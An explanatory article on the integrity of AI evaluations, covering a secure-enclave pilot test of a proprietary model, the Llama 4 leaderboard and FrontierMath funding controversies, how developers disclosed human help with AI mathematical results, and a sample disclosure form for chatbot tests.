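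Two organisations tested a proprietary AI model in turn, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a group that develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts. The tests were coordinated with PySyft, software made by OpenMined, which is also a nonprofit. The prompts were meant to draw out harmful content, such as help with cyberattacks, but the same method would work for trick questions.

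The tests ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides its data even from the computer's owner. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the pilot, set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's parameters and the code that runs it. The tester gathers the prompts and the code for the evaluation.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
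3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of the software it is running, and checks that this is the software they expected.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the prompts, so that each side can write code that works with the other's.
5. Each side sends its real files into the enclave through an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reads the other's code, with any secret parts blacked out, and approves it.
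7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

For AVERI's test, MLCommons supplied prompts that no model had processed. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies, and had its own staff judge them.

The chip signs the hash in step 3 using secret numbers its manufacturer built into it, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. The chip also creates a new key each time an enclave starts and encrypts the enclave's memory with it, so a cloud company's staff would see only scrambled data if they inspected the memory. The cloud company would need the manufacturer's help to read the prompts or secretly run different software.

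Step 6 is harder, because a developer doesn't want to reveal how its model works, but hidden code could copy the prompts and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting developers black out a piece of code only if every operation in it is on an approved list. Adding two lists of numbers is safe, for example, because it can't send anything over a network.

Google didn't fully meet this condition in the pilot. Rewriting all of its proprietary operations would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code. The two sides also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report on the enclave's software.

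Google provided both the model and the cloud service. On another company's cloud, Google would have needed that company's help to bypass the enclave. The pilot therefore protects well against prompts entering the training data by accident, but less well against deliberate cheating by Google, of which there is no sign.

Even so, it went well beyond the trial that Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran with OpenMined's software in 2024. That trial used GPT-2, a model anyone can download, and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had anything secret to protect.

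An enclave slows the computing by less than 5%, but Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main burden. The pilot needed only one specialised chip. The next step is to extend the method to the largest models, which need many connected machines.

### What a sealed test leaves open

Even a perfect enclave would prove only that Google didn't receive these prompts through the test. Google could still have trained Gemini on similar ones. MLCommons releases practice prompts for the same benchmark, and a developer could use them to raise its model's score on the hidden ones, just as training on half of a set of reasoning problems made Olmo 3 better at the other half.

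Keeping trick questions secret doesn't make them good, and they still need a mix of correct answers. Trask and colleagues reported no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method but not about Gemini.

The tester can't see the parameters, so they have to trust the developer to load the same model that the public uses. They can partly check this by giving both the sealed model and the public one the same 50 questions, none of them secret, with the randomness turned off. If most of the replies differ, the two are probably different models or have different settings.

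The name "double-blind" is misleading. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the researchers who assess them know who got the real drug, so their expectations can't affect the result. AVERI's staff knew they were judging Gemini. The pilot kept each side's property secret from the other, which Bucknall and colleagues more accurately call mutual privacy. First Proof uses "double blind" in a sense much closer to the usual one. Its referees grade solutions labelled with random animal names, and only the editors know which system wrote each one.

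### Llama 4 and the version that topped the ranking

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised its second-place score on LMArena, a website where users compare two replies and vote for the better one without knowing which models wrote them. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which people couldn't download. When LMArena added the public version, it ranked around thirtieth.

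Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have been clearer about it. LMArena also changed its own rules. Hiding the models' names from the voters didn't prevent the mistake, because the voters judged the replies fairly but the result was attached to a different model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, also counted 27 versions that Meta had privately tested on the site before the release. Trask and colleagues cite the case as an example of the pressure on public benchmarks. Selecting the best of many versions inflates a score even if nobody tunes anything. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points above the true one.

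A tester can avoid the first problem by naming the exact snapshot and choosing one the public can use. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers who don't want to reveal details could give each version an arbitrary identifier. The second problem requires the developer to state how many versions it tried.

### FrontierMath and the company that paid for the test

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems on which leading models scored less than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

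OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, but admitted it should have been more open with contributors. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and it scored about 10%. The drop doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. The released o3 was a different version from the one announced in December, OpenAI may have let its version compute for longer, and the two tests used different selections of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access, but outsiders had no good way to rule out misuse.

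To address this, Epoch AI held back the solutions to about 50 problems. If a model does much worse on these than on the rest, its developer may have used the solutions it had. But with only 50 problems held back, this comparison can detect only a large effect. For a model that scores around 25%, with about 250 other problems for comparison, the gap would have to be about 13 percentage points to be unlikely to occur by chance.

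First Proof also takes money from companies whose models it tests, including unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. However, it discloses the donations, spends them on creating problems and grading solutions, and doesn't use them to pay its editors or directors. It also doesn't let the companies keep the problems. Trial runs in April 2026 sent problems to commercial models about a month before the main test, but under zero data retention. The organisers left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of those runs because it wasn't available on those terms.

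### How people described their help with mathematical results

In mathematics, outsiders can often determine whether an answer is correct, so the remaining question is how much people helped. The 2026 announcements varied widely in how much detail they gave about that help.

In February, First Proof published ten problems and let anyone try them for a week. As Nature reported, there was no way to check independently that the AI systems had received no human help. OpenAI tried all ten with a model it hadn't released, and described the help its staff gave in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026):

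- They sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts.
- They asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented on them.
- They passed material between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

The model was also still in training and solved more of the problems as the days passed, so the results come from more than one version of it. OpenAI thought at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct, and acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

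Choosing the best of a model's attempts can be a large contribution, even if the person choosing writes none of the answer. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and an expert who can recognise a correct proof picks from four attempts, the success rate rises from 30% to 76%, which is the model's pass@4.

First Proof ran its later tests itself. In the second batch, each system had 24 hours to solve the ten problems in one go, without any human replies. Abouzaid and colleagues call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed", compared with "not verified" in February. Developers' staff could still have stepped in during the 24 hours, because the commercial models ran on their companies' servers. But the staff would have had to notice the problems among ordinary requests and solve research-level mathematics within that time.

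For the third batch, First Proof (2026) reported that the best system, ProofCouncil, answered nine of ten problems correctly with no human input, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven. ProofCouncil, a program by an academic team, calls several companies' models, including GPT-6 Astra, so its score reflects the whole system, not any one model. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, and GPT-6 Astra cost $36. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to the prompt given to GPT-6 Astra, the other systems' code and the logs, so readers can check what each system received.

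On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that most of the problems got only a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Those ten also came with a condensed summary of the model's attempts.

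OpenAI did disclose that it had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on about 9% of them. OpenAI classed 63% of those results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems it tried. Without the total, readers couldn't have told whether the model solves most open problems or only a small share of those it is given.

Later in October, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presented a faster method for a logic problem that researchers had expected always to need exponential time. Anthropic stated that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. This statement is clear about the most important step, but it doesn't cover the choice of problem or the work of turning the core algorithm into a finished paper, so people could have helped with either.

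In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge credits himself and Claude and indicates roughly when the balance changed, but this is one participant's recollection. Readers would need the dated messages between them to see which ideas came from whom.

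The table shows what readers have to take on trust in each case.

| Result | What readers take on trust |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's First Proof entries | Which hints led to which proofs |
| First Proof's third batch | That nobody at the model companies stepped in |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | The prompts for all but ten of the proofs |
| Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm | That nobody gave the model a useful idea before it found the core |
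| The Riemann hypothesis | How Alpöge and Claude divided the work |

### A correct proof and its finder

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day. This settled whether the proof was right, but not whether it came from Claude, Alpöge or someone else, because Lean's check doesn't depend on who wrote the lines.

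Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means the same as the original problem. Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had compared the formal statements with the original problems. Both checks are about correctness, so even careful ones don't show who had the idea.

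A system can also work without help and still rely on someone else's idea. Richard Schwartz contributed a problem to First Proof's second batch that was a new version of a theorem he had already published about paper Möbius bands. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof. Several solutions followed his phrasing, in places line by line, and reused his labels for points without citing him. Nobody helped the systems during the test, and adapting the proof took real ability, but the central idea was Schwartz's. GPT-5, by contrast, only had to find finished solutions to the Erdős problems it looked up in 2025.

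A researcher can test whether human hints were necessary by running the same snapshot again without them and with search off. The snapshot must date from before the solution appeared. Suppose it succeeds in six of ten runs with the hints and in none of ten without. If the hints made no difference, a gap that large would happen about 1% of the time. Repeated runs may cost too much for a proof as long as Alpöge's, in which case the saved conversations are the best evidence.

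### A short disclosure form

Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the mathematician Terence Tao found announcements of AI results often left out the failures, the cost, the extent of human guidance, and how much of the solution was already in print. People who post a chatbot's answer to a trick question usually leave out the same things, though the cost rarely matters there.

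Hints are the easiest kind of help to overlook. If a tester asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers, the question is a hint that the answer was wrong. When the only choices are walking and driving, it also gives away the right answer. The tester should count every message after the original question as a hint and score the first reply separately.

The form below is filled in for an invented test.

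| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "A weighbridge 70 metres from my house is going to weigh my caravan, which is in my drive. Should I walk there or drive?" |
| Correct answer | Drive, because the car has to tow the caravan there |
| Earlier exposure | Written on 2 November 2026 without a chatbot; four friends answered it on paper; hash posted on 3 November |
| Snapshot | examplechat-2026-10-12, through the developer interface, on 5 November |
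| Prompts and settings | No system prompt; the question exactly as above; temperature 1 |
| Attempts | 20, fixed beforehand, each in a new conversation |
| Result | 17 correct, 2 wrong, 1 evasive; 95% interval for the success rate 64% to 95% |
| Selection | One of 12 questions in the hashed file; all 12 results published, with no other questions tried |
| Search, tools and memory | All off |
| Human hints | None; no message after the question |
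| Edits | None; all 20 replies published in full |
| Developer's role | No funding and no access before the test; the company received the question on 5 November |
| Unknown | Whether similar questions were in the training data, and whether the company kept this one |

Someone who tested an app can use the same form but will have to write "unknown" for the system prompt and probably for the snapshot. If they have only a screenshot of one good answer, they should also report how many times they asked, or write "unknown".
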